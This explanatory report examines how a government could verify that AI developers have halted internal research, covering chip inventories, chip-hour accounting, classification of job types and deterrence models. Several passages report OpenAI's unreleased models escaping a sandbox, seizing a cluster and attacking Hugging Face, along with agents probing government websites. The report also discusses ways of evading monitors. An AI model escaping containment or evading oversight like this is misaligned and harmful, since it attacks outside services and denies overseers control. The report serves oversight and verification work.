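# Verifying a Halt of Internal AI Research through Compute Accounting and Hardware Mechanisms

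## Why a halt of AI research is hard to see from outside

Verifying a halt of AI research means gathering evidence that a company (the developer) has stopped some or all of its internal research after a government ordered it to. The body that checks this (the verifier) is a government agency or someone acting for one. The developer does its research on computers it controls, often the same machines that serve its customers. A data center draws electricity and gives off heat whatever it computes, so the verifier can't tell from these alone whether it is running research. Forbidden research produces a better model, which the developer can keep in-house for months.

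### What runs on a research cluster

An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI models, usually a graphics processor (GPU) from Nvidia or a tensor processing unit (TPU) from Google. A common type of server holds eight accelerators, a rack holds several servers, and a cluster connects many racks through a network fast enough for thousands of accelerators to work on one problem. Engineers submit jobs, such as training runs or tests, to a program called a scheduler, which finds free accelerators, starts each job and releases the chips when it ends. The scheduler's log is the closest thing to a written record of what a cluster has done, but the developer runs the scheduler, chooses the job names and can edit the log.

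Most jobs the scheduler starts are either training or inference. A model consists of a very large set of numbers called weights. In training, the accelerators run the model on a batch of data, compute how its error $L$ would change with each weight, and move every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error: $w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla L(w)$, where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Inference means running the model with its weights fixed, as when a chatbot answers a question.

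Research uses both training and inference. The most conspicuous job is pretraining, in which a new model acquires its basic abilities from a huge body of data. It occupies a large block of accelerators for weeks or months. Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model attempts tasks such as programming problems, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, which can take more computing than the weight updates, so for much of the time a reinforcement learning run resembles a service answering requests.

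Researchers also test each new data mixture or changed architecture on a small model, using a handful of accelerators for a few hours, before trying it in a large run. No single experiment would attract attention, but a developer runs a great many and uses the results to decide what goes into the next large run.

Research agents, which are AI models that do research tasks themselves, are hard to detect from their compute use. They write code, launch experiments and analyse the results. The experiments may be training jobs, but the agent itself runs only on inference. At the chip level, an agent rewriting the developer's training code performs the same kind of computation as a model helping a customer with a web page, on different text. *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) describes checks meant to establish that a cluster does nothing except inference from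 permitted models. A cluster full of research agents could pass such a check if the agents run on a permitted model.

How much this matters depends on how much research the agents do, and the evidence is mixed. IFP, a Washington think tank, divides the work into software engineering and "research taste", the judgment of which experiments are worth trying. It finds fast gains in software engineering and less clear gains in research taste. It cites a project on an open problem in AI safety in which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers with a similar time budget of five to seven days. METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities, spent August to October 2026 inside Anthropic. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a newsletter piece hostile to the company, METR found that capability on well-specified tasks was improving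 about twice as fast as before (with a range of 1.3 to 3 times) and attributed around 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. IFP also notes that independent benchmarking by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up as of August. Even on a cautious reading, some research would continue if a halt stopped all training but left the agents running, because they could still write training code and plan experiments for use after the halt.

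### A person standing beside a server

An inspector standing next to a server in a data center would notice much the same fan noise, warm air and blinking network lights whether the machine was answering customers, training a successor model or running a research agent. She could count the accelerators and copy down their serial numbers. She could not see what the machine was computing, because the weights are unlabelled numbers in memory and the network traffic is light inside glass fibre. If the developer gave her a screen, she could read how busy each chip was, how much memory it used and the name of the running program, but the developer's staff chose that name, so it may not describe what the program does.

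An outside observer also learns little from where a server sits in the building. A developer can use software to switch accelerators between serving customers and research, and has a commercial reason to, because customer demand rises and falls and idle chips are expensive. A total shutdown would be easy to recognise because the halls would go dark and silent, but the halts people usually propose are narrower. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) explains that companies could stop building stronger models while the public went on using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. This would make a halt far cheaper, but the data centres would keep running, so a bystander would have no visible sign that research had stopped.

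Instruments can detect more than an inspector can see or hear. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used a sensor on a GPU's electricity supply to distinguish hidden training from declared work in a laboratory test. Customers are no better placed than an inspector, because a user who queries a model today cannot check that the answer came from the model the company names. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) proposes using cryptographic proofs to make this check possible.

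Sometimes a developer doesn't know what is running on its own machines. In July 2026, several copies of unreleased OpenAI models broke out of an isolated internal test environment, took over an OpenAI computing cluster and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. If asked during those days what was running on its machines, OpenAI would have unknowingly given a wrong answer. A verifier therefore has to guard against honest mistakes as well as lies.

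### The pauses of 2026

Researchers have worked on checkable claims about AI development since 2020, according to *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* by Amodo, an engineering firm that builds tools for checking such claims and so has an interest in the subject. A run of announcements in 2026 made the question practical. In June, Anthropic argued that it should be possible to slow or temporarily stop the most advanced AI work, as Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic's own pledge that month applied only if every rival slowed down too. Such a pledge can take effect only if each company can tell whether the others have stopped.

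The employees' letter "Pacing the Frontier" followed on 28 July. Over 1,300 people working at frontier AI companies asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. According to Fortune's experts, no company can credibly slow down alone because it would lose ground to less careful rivals, so the laboratories wanted neutral, government-backed guidance that would make a slowdown verifiable and binding on everyone at once. IFP is sympathetic but complains that "pacing" is vague enough to cover many different policies. This vagueness is also a problem for verifiers, who need to know which jobs must stop.

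Meanwhile, companies had begun to announce their own pauses. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused frontier training efforts in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. 80,000 Hours, apparently describing the same episode, says OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks. The two accounts don't quite match, and an outsider would have had to ask OpenAI which jobs had stopped. According to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models*, OpenAI paused again in September, for the second time in three months, after its agents had probed government websites.

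In the best documented case, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to the passage reproduced on the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the delay was meant to improve the security of the weights and the quality of the model's alignment (how far its behaviour matches what its makers intend), and no incident had prompted it. "Paused" is the forum's word. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay containing the announcement, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Smaller-scale internal research continued during the delay, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026). The company therefore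 had no reason to leave its accelerators idle, and a person standing beside one in December would have noticed nothing unusual.

Outsiders had little evidence that Anthropic kept to this. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. The one independent piece of evidence it found is Anthropic's prospectus for its stock-market listing, filed on 26 October, which already mentioned a delay of more than a month. Because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, even this critic believes the schedule changed in some way. That's decent evidence, but it depends on securities law and covers one planned run, not the rest of the cluster.

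Anthropic's other new commitment is even harder to observe. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable, though it may use it for alignment, security and safety work. To verify this, an outsider would need to know what the company used the model for during those 14 days. Tech Trenches found nothing in the essay about anyone checking compliance during the 14 days or logging which jobs used the new model.

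In November OpenAI signed agreements giving access to four outside assessors, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists what they will study, including whether models could covertly work against their developers and how well OpenAI monitors its largest reinforcement learning run. The list does not include confirming a pause. The access is also narrower than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September, as thezvi complains in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. For example, Apollo may not publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Still, if assessors were asked to check for a large prohibited run, those who can see source code, training data and monitoring systems would be much better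 placed to notice one than the inspector in the server hall.

### One government and its companies, or two rival governments

Companies chose all of these pauses themselves. Unlike a newsletter writer or rival company, a government that ordered one could subpoena records, search buildings, question staff under oath and punish false answers. In November California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general alleged some 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". That case isn't about a halt, but it shows a government using its own courts against a developer.

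Little law has been written for this purpose. According to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), a 2023 US executive order required companies to notify the government of plans to train models with more than 10^26 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). The order relied on the companies' own reports, and a new president revoked it in January 2025. The newer texts are drafts. A congressional discussion draft of June 2026 provides for "independent verification organizations", in effect outside auditors. According to Tech Trenches, a bill that Anthropic was promoting in October would have let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a model, but only if the model threatened to cause more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, in the near future. Amodei's November outline goes further and includes speed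 limits on AI systems that improve AI, though Tech Trenches notes that it includes no bill text or sponsor for them.

The technical problem remains even when investigators have legal powers. A subpoena only produces records that exist, and investigators learn nothing from a log entry with an innocuous name until they know to ask about it. Technical evidence is useful here mainly because it shows investigators where to look, and the threat of punishment gives the developer a reason to explain whatever they find. This requires moderate trust. The government has to believe that most employees won't lie under oath for their employer, and the developer has to believe that officials will keep its model weights and trade secrets safe.

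Rival states have almost none of that. Neither can search the other's data centers or jail the other's engineers, and each has to assume that the other government might help a company cheat, perhaps by tampering with the chips or the measuring devices. Each will also worry that an instrument installed to check for training could be used to steal model weights or military secrets. Amodo proposes that the parties agree on a narrow set of claims that outsiders can check while everything else stays hidden, so that neither has to "naively trust" the other. Both would rely instead on devices and mathematics that each side has examined. Most of the technical literature addresses this harder case. A method that works against a hostile state should usually work for a government at home too, perhaps at needless expense, but a method that depends on subpoenas won't work for a treaty.

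It is disputed whether a slowdown within the United States would be enough by itself. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks of AI "very small", and Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reads him as thinking that a domestic slowdown could probably achieve this. Lifland himself thinks that very small risk requires many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead over China allows, and so probably an international agreement. The answer depends mainly on how long it takes to learn to build AI systems safely. Checks on clusters can't settle that, but they do affect how burdensome an agreement would be.

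As of early December 2026, nobody has deployed a complete verification system for either case. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, writes that the tools "aren't ready to deploy today" and that a treaty to pause training now would probably mean shutting data centers down and relying on inspectors and satellites. He says he is no expert and leaned heavily on AI for his research, but specialists describe much the same situation. Amodo reports pilot systems on racks of servers, and IFP lists a fully verifiable data center among the things that government and industry should build. A government that ordered a halt this winter could power down whole data centers, which would cut off the developer's customers as well as its researchers, or it could leave them running and depend largely on the developer's records and what its employees were willing to say.

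## Writing the halt as claims that can be checked

An order to stop research covers what people do, but most of the evidence a verifier can collect is about machines, such as how many accelerators a company has, which jobs they ran and for how long. The verifier therefore has to start by writing down what would be true of the clusters if research had stopped. Each statement must be specific enough that a record, a measurement or a witness could show it is false. "The company has paused frontier research" is too vague, but "From 1 March to 1 June, no job on the listed clusters changed the weights of a model with more than ten billion weights" is specific enough. It might still be a poor rule, because research agents could keep working under it.

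*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) works out what a verifier has to establish once a rule is written. It leaves open whether the rule serves its purpose, which is a separate and difficult problem. It is a working paper, mostly from the research institute RAND, without formal peer review. Baker and colleagues had rival states in mind, but they note that the inspected party could equally be a private company.

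### Four claims that add up to a halt

The scheme starts with declarations. Every organization that owns or uses a large amount of AI compute reports which clusters it has and what it ran on them, including the model weights, data and training code. Ideally it does this through technology that lets the verifier test the material without being able to copy it. After that, a developer can break the rule only through a job it declared or through one it didn't. Baker and colleagues split each of these in two, which gives four sub-goals:

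- The developer describes its declared jobs truthfully (1.A). If it reports that a job answered customer requests with a certain model, the job did that and not something else.
- The declared jobs comply with the order (1.B). A developer might describe a forbidden job quite honestly and hope that nobody notices the problem.
- The known clusters run nothing undeclared (2.A).
- The developer has no hidden clusters (2.B), either in a corner of a known data center or at a separate site.

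If all four claims are true, no large prohibited job took place. A developer who wants to cheat needs only one of them to be false, and would sensibly choose the one with the weakest check. Baker and colleagues conclude that the chance of catching a violation is roughly the chance at the worst-covered sub-goal. A verifier who would catch 99% of false job descriptions but only 20% of hidden clusters would therefore catch a cheating developer about 20% of the time, and better tests of job descriptions wouldn't change that. They also point out a gap in this reasoning. A developer could run part of a forbidden project in the unexplained hours of a known cluster and the rest in a small hidden one, staying under the limit in both places. They propose a buffer, such as setting the limit for each sub-goal at half the overall limit.

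Hidden clusters are probably the weak point in a treaty, but they look easier to detect when a government is checking its own companies, at least those that rent their hardware. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The verifier can ask the cloud companies for their own lists of what a developer rents and compare them with the developer's, so hiding a large rented cluster would require two companies to lie. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory have no outside provider, since their parent companies own the chips and also use them for other things. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind's share of Google's chips at the end of 2025 was between 1 million and 2.5 million H100 equivalents (the H100 is an Nvidia data-center GPU that researchers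 use as a common unit). An order addressed to DeepMind would first have to specify which of Google's chips it covers.

### What each kind of job looks like

The order also has to name the jobs it forbids, preferably by features that leave a physical trace. Apart from size and duration, the most useful of these are whether weights change and how much data moves between accelerators. When many accelerators train one model together, they must repeatedly exchange gradients, the lists of adjustments to the weights. For a model with a trillion weights, one full set at two bytes each is two terabytes. A group of accelerators answering a question also exchanges a lot of data internally if the model is too big for one chip, but it sends out only the answer, a few kilobytes of tokens (fragments of words). *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024)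 proposes using this difference by giving groups of, say, 128 chips fast internal links and an outside connection wide enough for tokens but too narrow for gradients.

Developers publish little about their smaller jobs, so the sizes below without a named source are rough. Epoch AI estimated the figures for OpenAI's models, and those for small experiments come from *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025).

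| Job | Accelerators and duration | Traffic between accelerators | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Tens of thousands for months. Epoch AI puts GPT-4.5's final run at 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days | Heavy and continuous across the whole block | All change at every step, producing a new model |
| Reinforcement learning | Days to months. Epoch AI assumed 1% to 30% of the base model's compute for OpenAI's early reasoning models; newer runs can be far larger | Light between groups while the model produces attempts, heavy during updates | Change in rounds, with fresh copies sent to the chips producing attempts |
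| Fine-tuning and patching | From one server to a few hundred accelerators, for hours or days | Heavy, within a small block | Small changes to an existing model, or a small add-on file |
| Small experiments | Often eight H100s or fewer, as Barnett found; tests of how to spread a model over many chips need more, briefly | Heavy, often inside a single server | Those of a small model, usually thrown away |
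| Evaluations | A few to several hundred, for hours or days | Light between groups | Fixed, unless the testers fine-tune the model to bring out hidden abilities |
| Safety research | Any of the above, mostly the smaller ones | Same as the job it uses | Fixed or changing |
| Research agents | Depends on how many agents run; possibly day and night | Light between groups | Fixed in the agent, but it may launch jobs that change others |
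| Customer service | Very many, rising and falling with demand | Light between groups | Fixed |

Safety research has no distinctive physical profile. Training a small model to see whether it learns to deceive can look the same, at the server level and above, as training one to see whether a new architecture learns faster. If an order exempts safety work, as Anthropic's 14-day pledge does, the verifier therefore has to establish a job's purpose from code, documents or people. The same evidence is needed to distinguish research agents from customer service.

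The smaller jobs consume most of the research budget. Epoch AI estimates, from figures OpenAI showed investors, that the company spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024. Denain and Wu (2026) found in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that the final training runs of its released models took only 9.6% of that. The rest went on experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. Final runs also took a minority of the spending at two much smaller Chinese companies, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. These are shares of money, and experiments leave chips idle more often than large runs do, so final runs would make up a larger share of the computation performed. Still, a halt on final runs alone would have left about nine tenths of OpenAI's R&D compute spending untouched.

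The balance has since shifted. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and inference. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates from the prospectus that serving paying customers took at most 27% of Anthropic's compute bill in the first half of 2026, while training, research and the company's own use of Claude took about two thirds or more. Anthropic treats its compute as one shared resource and doesn't disclose how it divides it. A verifier could use such ratios as a first check. If a developer that spent two thirds of its compute on research reports a halt but its clusters stay as busy as before, it should be able to identify the customers now using that compute. Anthropic could perhaps do so, since it says that demand exceeds its supply of compute.

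### Three forms of order

The simplest order is to turn everything off. The verifier has to establish that its list of clusters is complete (2.B) and that nothing on the list is running (2.A). Since there are no jobs to declare, it hardly needs to check whether the developer describes jobs truthfully or whether the jobs comply. The main difficulty becomes computing outside the developer's own clusters. The developer's staff could rent a few servers under another name, or keep writing training code with a competitor's chatbot, so the order would have to cover computing that the developer buys as well as computing it controls. A total shutdown also ends the developer's safety research.

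A milder order allows inference from approved models only. The verifier then has to show that every model loaded on the clusters is on the approved list, that no job alters weights, and that the accelerators did no other work. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, considers both a list of permitted models and a list of banned ones and leans towards permitted models, because nobody can reliably show that a given model is incapable of AI research. A ban list that identifies models by a hash of their weights also fails if someone changes a single weight, because the new hash isn't on the list.

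Because research agents can run on an approved model, a halt that covers them needs a further claim about the content of the work, such as "no approved model wrote or tested code for training a more capable model". To check that claim, a person or program has to read the requests and answers. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Cankaya considers the use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose the hardest violation to detect, and argues that a system able to catch it would also catch unapproved models and covert training. The alternative is to approve only models that are bad at AI research. Developers could filter the training data, train the model to refuse such work, or test what it can do, but Scher judges all of these methods unreliable at present. The rule might also exclude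 the models that customers pay for.

Reinforcement learning also complicates this check. A run that keeps updating its model would fail at the first update. But a developer could have an approved model attempt a million programming problems, save the graded attempts, and train on them when the halt ends. Every job during the halt would be inference from an approved model. Whether that counts as a violation depends on the wording of the order, so the drafters should decide this in advance.

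A developer needs to do some training to repair faults in the models it serves, so one kind of order permits training under a cap. Barnett distinguishes a cap on total operations, such as 10^21 floating-point operations (FLOP) a month, from a cap on the hardware somebody may own or use. Either way, the verifier has to show that the developer has declared every training job at its true size and that the declared jobs aren't pieces of one bigger job. A developer could train up to the cap one month, save the weights, and continue the next month under a new job name, so the count should follow the model and include all the computing that went into its starting weights. Jobs can also be split across sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with around 5,000 chips each could carry out a large run together, which makes it risky to exempt small sites. Anthropic's postponement of a single pretraining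 run comes closest to this kind of order, with a cap that only that run would have exceeded.

Cankaya expects that totals, such as the operations spent on training or the share of compute used for training rather than inference, would be of little use for checking compliance with rules on particular models and uses, so he wants evidence that identifies each job. A cap also permits a good deal of research, so the order has to state which purposes the permitted training may serve, and the verifier has to check them one by one (1.B). OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post from November 2026, proposes limits based partly on the result of training rather than the compute used, as measured by perplexity, or how well a base model predicts the next token. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi objects that the measure covers only pretraining and is hard to compare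 between laboratories. A verifier could also apply it only to models that the developer had handed over for testing.

### The smallest violation worth catching

No account of a large cluster balances exactly, so the verifier has to decide how much prohibited work it's prepared to miss. Baker and colleagues set their threshold at "large-scale" compute use, meaning what thousands of high-end chips can do over several months. Below that, they argue, checks would have to intrude on much smaller clusters, and methods that rely on sampling and estimates might not distinguish a small violation from noise. Their threshold suits rules on frontier models but is too high for a halt of research, because research takes much less compute.

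Barnett, also at MIRI, listed 36 innovations used in pretraining two openly documented models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He read the papers that introduced them and added up the computing used to train every model for each paper. The transformer, the architecture underlying nearly all current language models, came out of experiments on one machine with eight 2016-era GPUs. About half of the innovations would have been possible with no more than eight H100s, or with no more operations than it took to train GPT-2, roughly 10^21. A quarter needed almost no operations because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and needed only a short test on a lot of hardware.

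An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak, so 10^21 operations take about 280 chip-hours at full speed, or roughly 800 to 1,900 at the 15% to 35% of peak that Denain and Wu assume for pretraining. Epoch AI's central estimate for OpenAI at the end of 2025 is 1.74 million H100 equivalents, which supply about 1.25 billion chip-hours in a month. One innovation of the GPT-2 size would use around a millionth of that, too little for any method of accounting for chip-hours to find.

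Multiplying Epoch AI's ranges for GPT-4.5's final training run gives between 86 million and 400 million chip-hours. If 1% of OpenAI's chip-hours went unexplained every month, hiding a run at the low end of that range would take about seven months. Accounting accurate to 1% might therefore be enough to rule out a new flagship model during a short halt, at least one built with 2024 methods. It could not rule out mid-sized work, because 1% of OpenAI's fleet is about 17,000 accelerators running continuously, several times the "thousands" that Baker and colleagues count as large-scale.

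The threshold that matters for research probably lies between these two extremes. Many ideas that do well in small experiments fail in big ones, so developers have to test them again at a larger scale before relying on them in an expensive run. Scher cites work by Gundlach and colleagues that found the benefit of several of the most important innovations depends on training scale. A halt that blocked these larger tests would leave a developer with many ideas but little evidence of which ones work.

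The size of the tests is uncertain, but Barnett's trends give a starting point. The hardware behind a typical innovation in his list roughly doubled each year. If that continued to 2028, the median would be about 1,000 H100s and 10^24 operations, or roughly one to two million chip-hours at realistic speeds. That is around 0.1% of a month's supply at OpenAI's 2025 size. To catch one such project in a month, the verifier would have to account for OpenAI's chip-hours to within about one part in a thousand, and that fraction is shrinking because OpenAI's fleet has been growing fast. A threshold in chip-hours, added up over all of a developer's jobs, makes more sense than a percentage. A million chip-hours is a tiny share of OpenAI's monthly supply but more than a tenth of what a company with 10,000 accelerators could use in a month.

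These numbers are rough. Barnett counted only experiments that made it into published papers, so the failed attempts are missing and real projects will have used more compute. But researchers who know that every chip-hour might expose them would learn to use less. He also left out reinforcement learning and everything that companies keep secret. No one has established how much covert research would defeat a halt. Cankaya treats this as an open question, and Scher does not address which research an agreement should forbid.

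### What chip records will miss

A good deal of research will fall below any threshold, so the verifier will need evidence that doesn't come from the chips. Scher's paper, the fullest list of options, catalogs 28 mechanisms for checking restrictions on AI research, only five of which concern what accelerators are doing. Scher wrote it with a draft treaty in mind, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which would combine controls on chips with the narrowest possible restrictions on research. The mechanisms are meant for three kinds of violator: a state with a secret project, a known and generally law-abiding developer, and scattered academics with modest resources. A domestic halt mostly concerns the known developer.

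Eight of the mechanisms are for finding covert projects, among them rewards for whistleblowers, interviews, search warrants and sting operations. Twelve apply to organizations that have declared themselves. An AI system could review all of a developer's code and report only whether it had found forbidden research, so that no inspector would need to read the code. Auditors could work inside the company full time, as resident inspectors have at American nuclear power plants since 1978. Five or more employees from different divisions could regularly sign statements that no restricted research is under way. This costs little, but Scher thinks it would be ineffective against a highly competent adversary. The five chip-based mechanisms are reviewing the code of training runs for new methods, scanning the content of inference, reviewing training data, classifying jobs by their physical behaviour,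 and restricting chips to approved models. The remaining three mechanisms are meant to prevent the creation or spread of dangerous models, algorithms and data.

Whistleblower channels, interviews and signed statements are available now because they need no new technology, unlike most chip-based methods. The number of people to watch is also limited. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands have the skills to advance the frontier, and in a domestic halt many of them would be on the developer's payroll.

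Reviewing training code could be especially useful for the threshold problem. A verifier may not detect an experiment on eight accelerators, but the result is of little use until the developer applies it in a large run, which a verifier can find. If inspectors compared the code of each permitted run with the methods known before the halt, they would notice an unexplained improvement. If the order forbids all training, they would have to wait for the first run after the halt to make this comparison, and the developer could then claim to have had the idea after the halt ended.

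### Deterring a developer that has to stay hidden

A verifier doesn't have to make violations impossible. Cankaya takes up an idea from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, the covert adversary: an opponent who will cheat if it can do so unnoticed and who has a lot to lose if it can't. Write $p$ for the chance that the verifier catches a violation, $C$ for what it then costs the developer and $G$ for what the developer expects to gain. Cheating doesn't pay when

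$$p \times C > G.$$

Suppose a secret six-week lead is worth $1 billion to a developer, and discovery would cost it $20 billion in fines, lost contracts and a lower share price. Cheating then loses money on average if the chance of detection is above 5%. A developer cheating in secret has to stay hidden every time, unlike an attacker who doesn't mind being seen and can keep trying, so checking a random sample of jobs can be enough to deter it. The size of the sample depends on how often the developer would have to cheat.

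The formula treats the developer as a single actor, which leaves out an advantage of the domestic case. The engineers who would have to run the forbidden jobs might go to prison, and they would get only a small share of the gain. Scher guesses that making frontier research a crime would cut the total effort going into it to between 1% and 10% of its former level, but calls the figure speculative. The estimate also depends on people believing that the government would enforce the law.

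The inequality can fail in several ways. A company that thinks it is months from a decisive lead may put $G$ so high that no fine matches it, and one close to bankruptcy has little to lose. The developer may also know more about $p$ than the verifier does, because it can build a copy of the monitoring equipment and practise evading it in private, as Cankaya points out. Detecting a discrepancy also doesn't prove an offence, since a hash that fails to match could come from cheating, a faulty memory chip or a bug in the checking software, and the mismatch doesn't reveal which. If the developer can pass off half of its violations as malfunctions, $p$ is in effect half what the equipment achieves. A verifier that treated every malfunction as a crime would soon wreck the arrangement, so Cankaya wants both sides to agree beforehand on a series of increasingly intrusive inquiries that ends in a finding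 of either error or intent.

The model also assumes that a cheater weighs the odds. When OpenAI's unreleased models took over one of its clusters in July 2026, nobody at the company had decided to break a rule, so a larger fine for deliberate cheating would have made no difference. A halt order could make the developer liable for prohibited jobs on its machines no matter who or what started them, which would at least give it a reason to look for them.

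## Accounting for every chip-hour

A cluster of known size can deliver only so many chip-hours in a month, and idle hours can't be saved for later. Compute accounting relies on this limit. If the developer can show where nearly all the chip-hours went, and the verifier can confirm it, too few are left for a large prohibited job. Scher and Thiergart describe a registry of what the chips did, checks that the registry is correct, and an argument that the leftover hours could not add up to a violation. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief from the United Nations' scientific advisory board, lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things outsiders could verify today or in the near future.

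The account for a month has the form

$$\text{available chip-hours} = \text{declared jobs} + \text{idle time} + \text{repairs} + \text{unexplained remainder}.$$

The verifier calculates the left-hand side from hardware evidence. The developer supplies the first three terms on the right, and the remainder is the left-hand side minus those terms. A small remainder is therefore only as reliable as the developer's three figures.

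### Counting the accelerators

Data-center accelerators have serial numbers, so the account starts with a list of each chip's serial number and location. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the documents that support such a list: purchase orders, invoices, carrier tracking data, bills of lading and warehouse receiving reports. Avellar and Grunewald wrote for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces export controls, but a domestic shipment, to Texas for example, produces most of the same documents. Because different companies write these documents, a developer that wanted to leave chips off its list would need the supplier's and carrier's records to omit them too.

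Avellar and Grunewald rate document checks as weak on their own, because people forge documents and hide purchases behind obscure companies. Shipping records also show only what has arrived over the years. Chips break, move between sites and get resold, so someone has to check in person which ones are in the building today.

The inspectors can check a random sample of chips instead of reading every label. If a fraction $f$ of the listed chips is missing, a random sample of $n$ chips will include none of the missing ones with a probability of about $(1-f)^n$. For example, if 2,000 of 100,000 listed chips are missing, a sample of 150 will include at least one of them with a probability of $1 - 0.98^{150}$, or about 95%. A missing chip matters because it could be in use for research at another site while the developer reports it as idle at this one.

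However, sampling chips from the list cannot reveal chips that the list omits, which are just as useful for secret research. Inspectors also need to pick racks at random, read the serial numbers there, and check them against the list.

Equipment labels can also be faked. In 2026 US prosecutors indicted three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro for allegedly conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Avellar and Grunewald recount that the scheme used non-working replica servers, repackaged with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in for machines already shipped. By their account, one defendant posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check the credentials of the people showing them round, test that the equipment works and look for tampered stickers.

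They also propose a check that doesn't require a site visit. The government would keep a central registry of chips and their owners, pick serial numbers at random and require the owners to send in those chips within 24 to 48 hours. The deadline would make it hard to retrieve a chip in time from somewhere it shouldn't be. For a domestic halt, owners would only have to get the chips to a nearby government office, and they could use spares in the meantime.

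Once the list is settled, multiplying the number of chips by the hours in the period gives the total. A site with 100,000 accelerators has 100,000 × 24 × 30 = 72 million available chip-hours in a 30-day month. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI's Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, was running 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips by December 2025.

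The parties have to agree when a new chip starts to count. If 5,000 accelerators arrive on day 20, they add 1.2 million chip-hours by the end of a 30-day month. The safest rule is probably to count from delivery and require the developer to explain why any chip was still in its box. Counting from the day the developer says it switched a chip on would let the developer influence the total.

### Matching the hours to jobs

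Three kinds of records show how the chips were used. The scheduler's log lists each job's name, its start and end times, the accelerators it used and the person who submitted it. A cloud provider's billing records show what hardware a customer rented and for how many hours. Utilization logs record measurements from each accelerator at short intervals, such as how busy it was and how much memory it was using.

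The verifier, or more likely a program the verifier has approved, then builds a timeline of jobs, idle periods and repairs for each serial number. Any gap goes into the remainder. If two jobs claim the same accelerators at the same time and the cluster doesn't allow sharing, one of the entries is wrong and may have been added as padding. The jobs should also add up to the total the cloud provider billed, a check that Avellar and Grunewald include in their procedure for auditing cloud companies.

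The scheduler may record customer inference as a single job that holds 30,000 accelerators for a month. Another program decides which model each of those accelerators loads and which requests it answers, so the verifier also needs the serving system's logs, with the number of requests and tokens per model per hour. Without them, the account would have only one entry for almost a third of the cluster.

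For a finished month the account might look like this. The numbers are invented, apart from the total.

| Entry | Chip-hours | Share | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared jobs | 61.20 million | 85% | Scheduler and serving logs, outputs of the jobs |
| Idle time | 8.64 million | 12% | Utilization readings, electricity use |
| Repairs | 0.72 million | 1% | Repair tickets, parts orders, returned chips |
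| Unexplained remainder | 1.44 million | 2% | None |
| Available | 72.00 million | 100% | Inventory |

Idle time is the easiest entry to falsify, because an idle chip has no output to show. If a tenth of the "idle" hours in the table were actually busy, they would be equivalent to another 1,200 accelerators running all month. Electricity readings can help check these entries. *Notes on software based compute usage verification*, a research note posted on LessWrong in December 2025, considers whether software alone could verify that chips are idle, by filling their memory with data that the developer must keep returning, which leaves little room for anything else. Its author hasn't tested the idea on an H100, warns that the note may contain major errors, and thinks it may make more sense to switch the chips off or have a trusted party set up their software. The author also considers checking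 whether the chips are hot a good way to show that they are idle.

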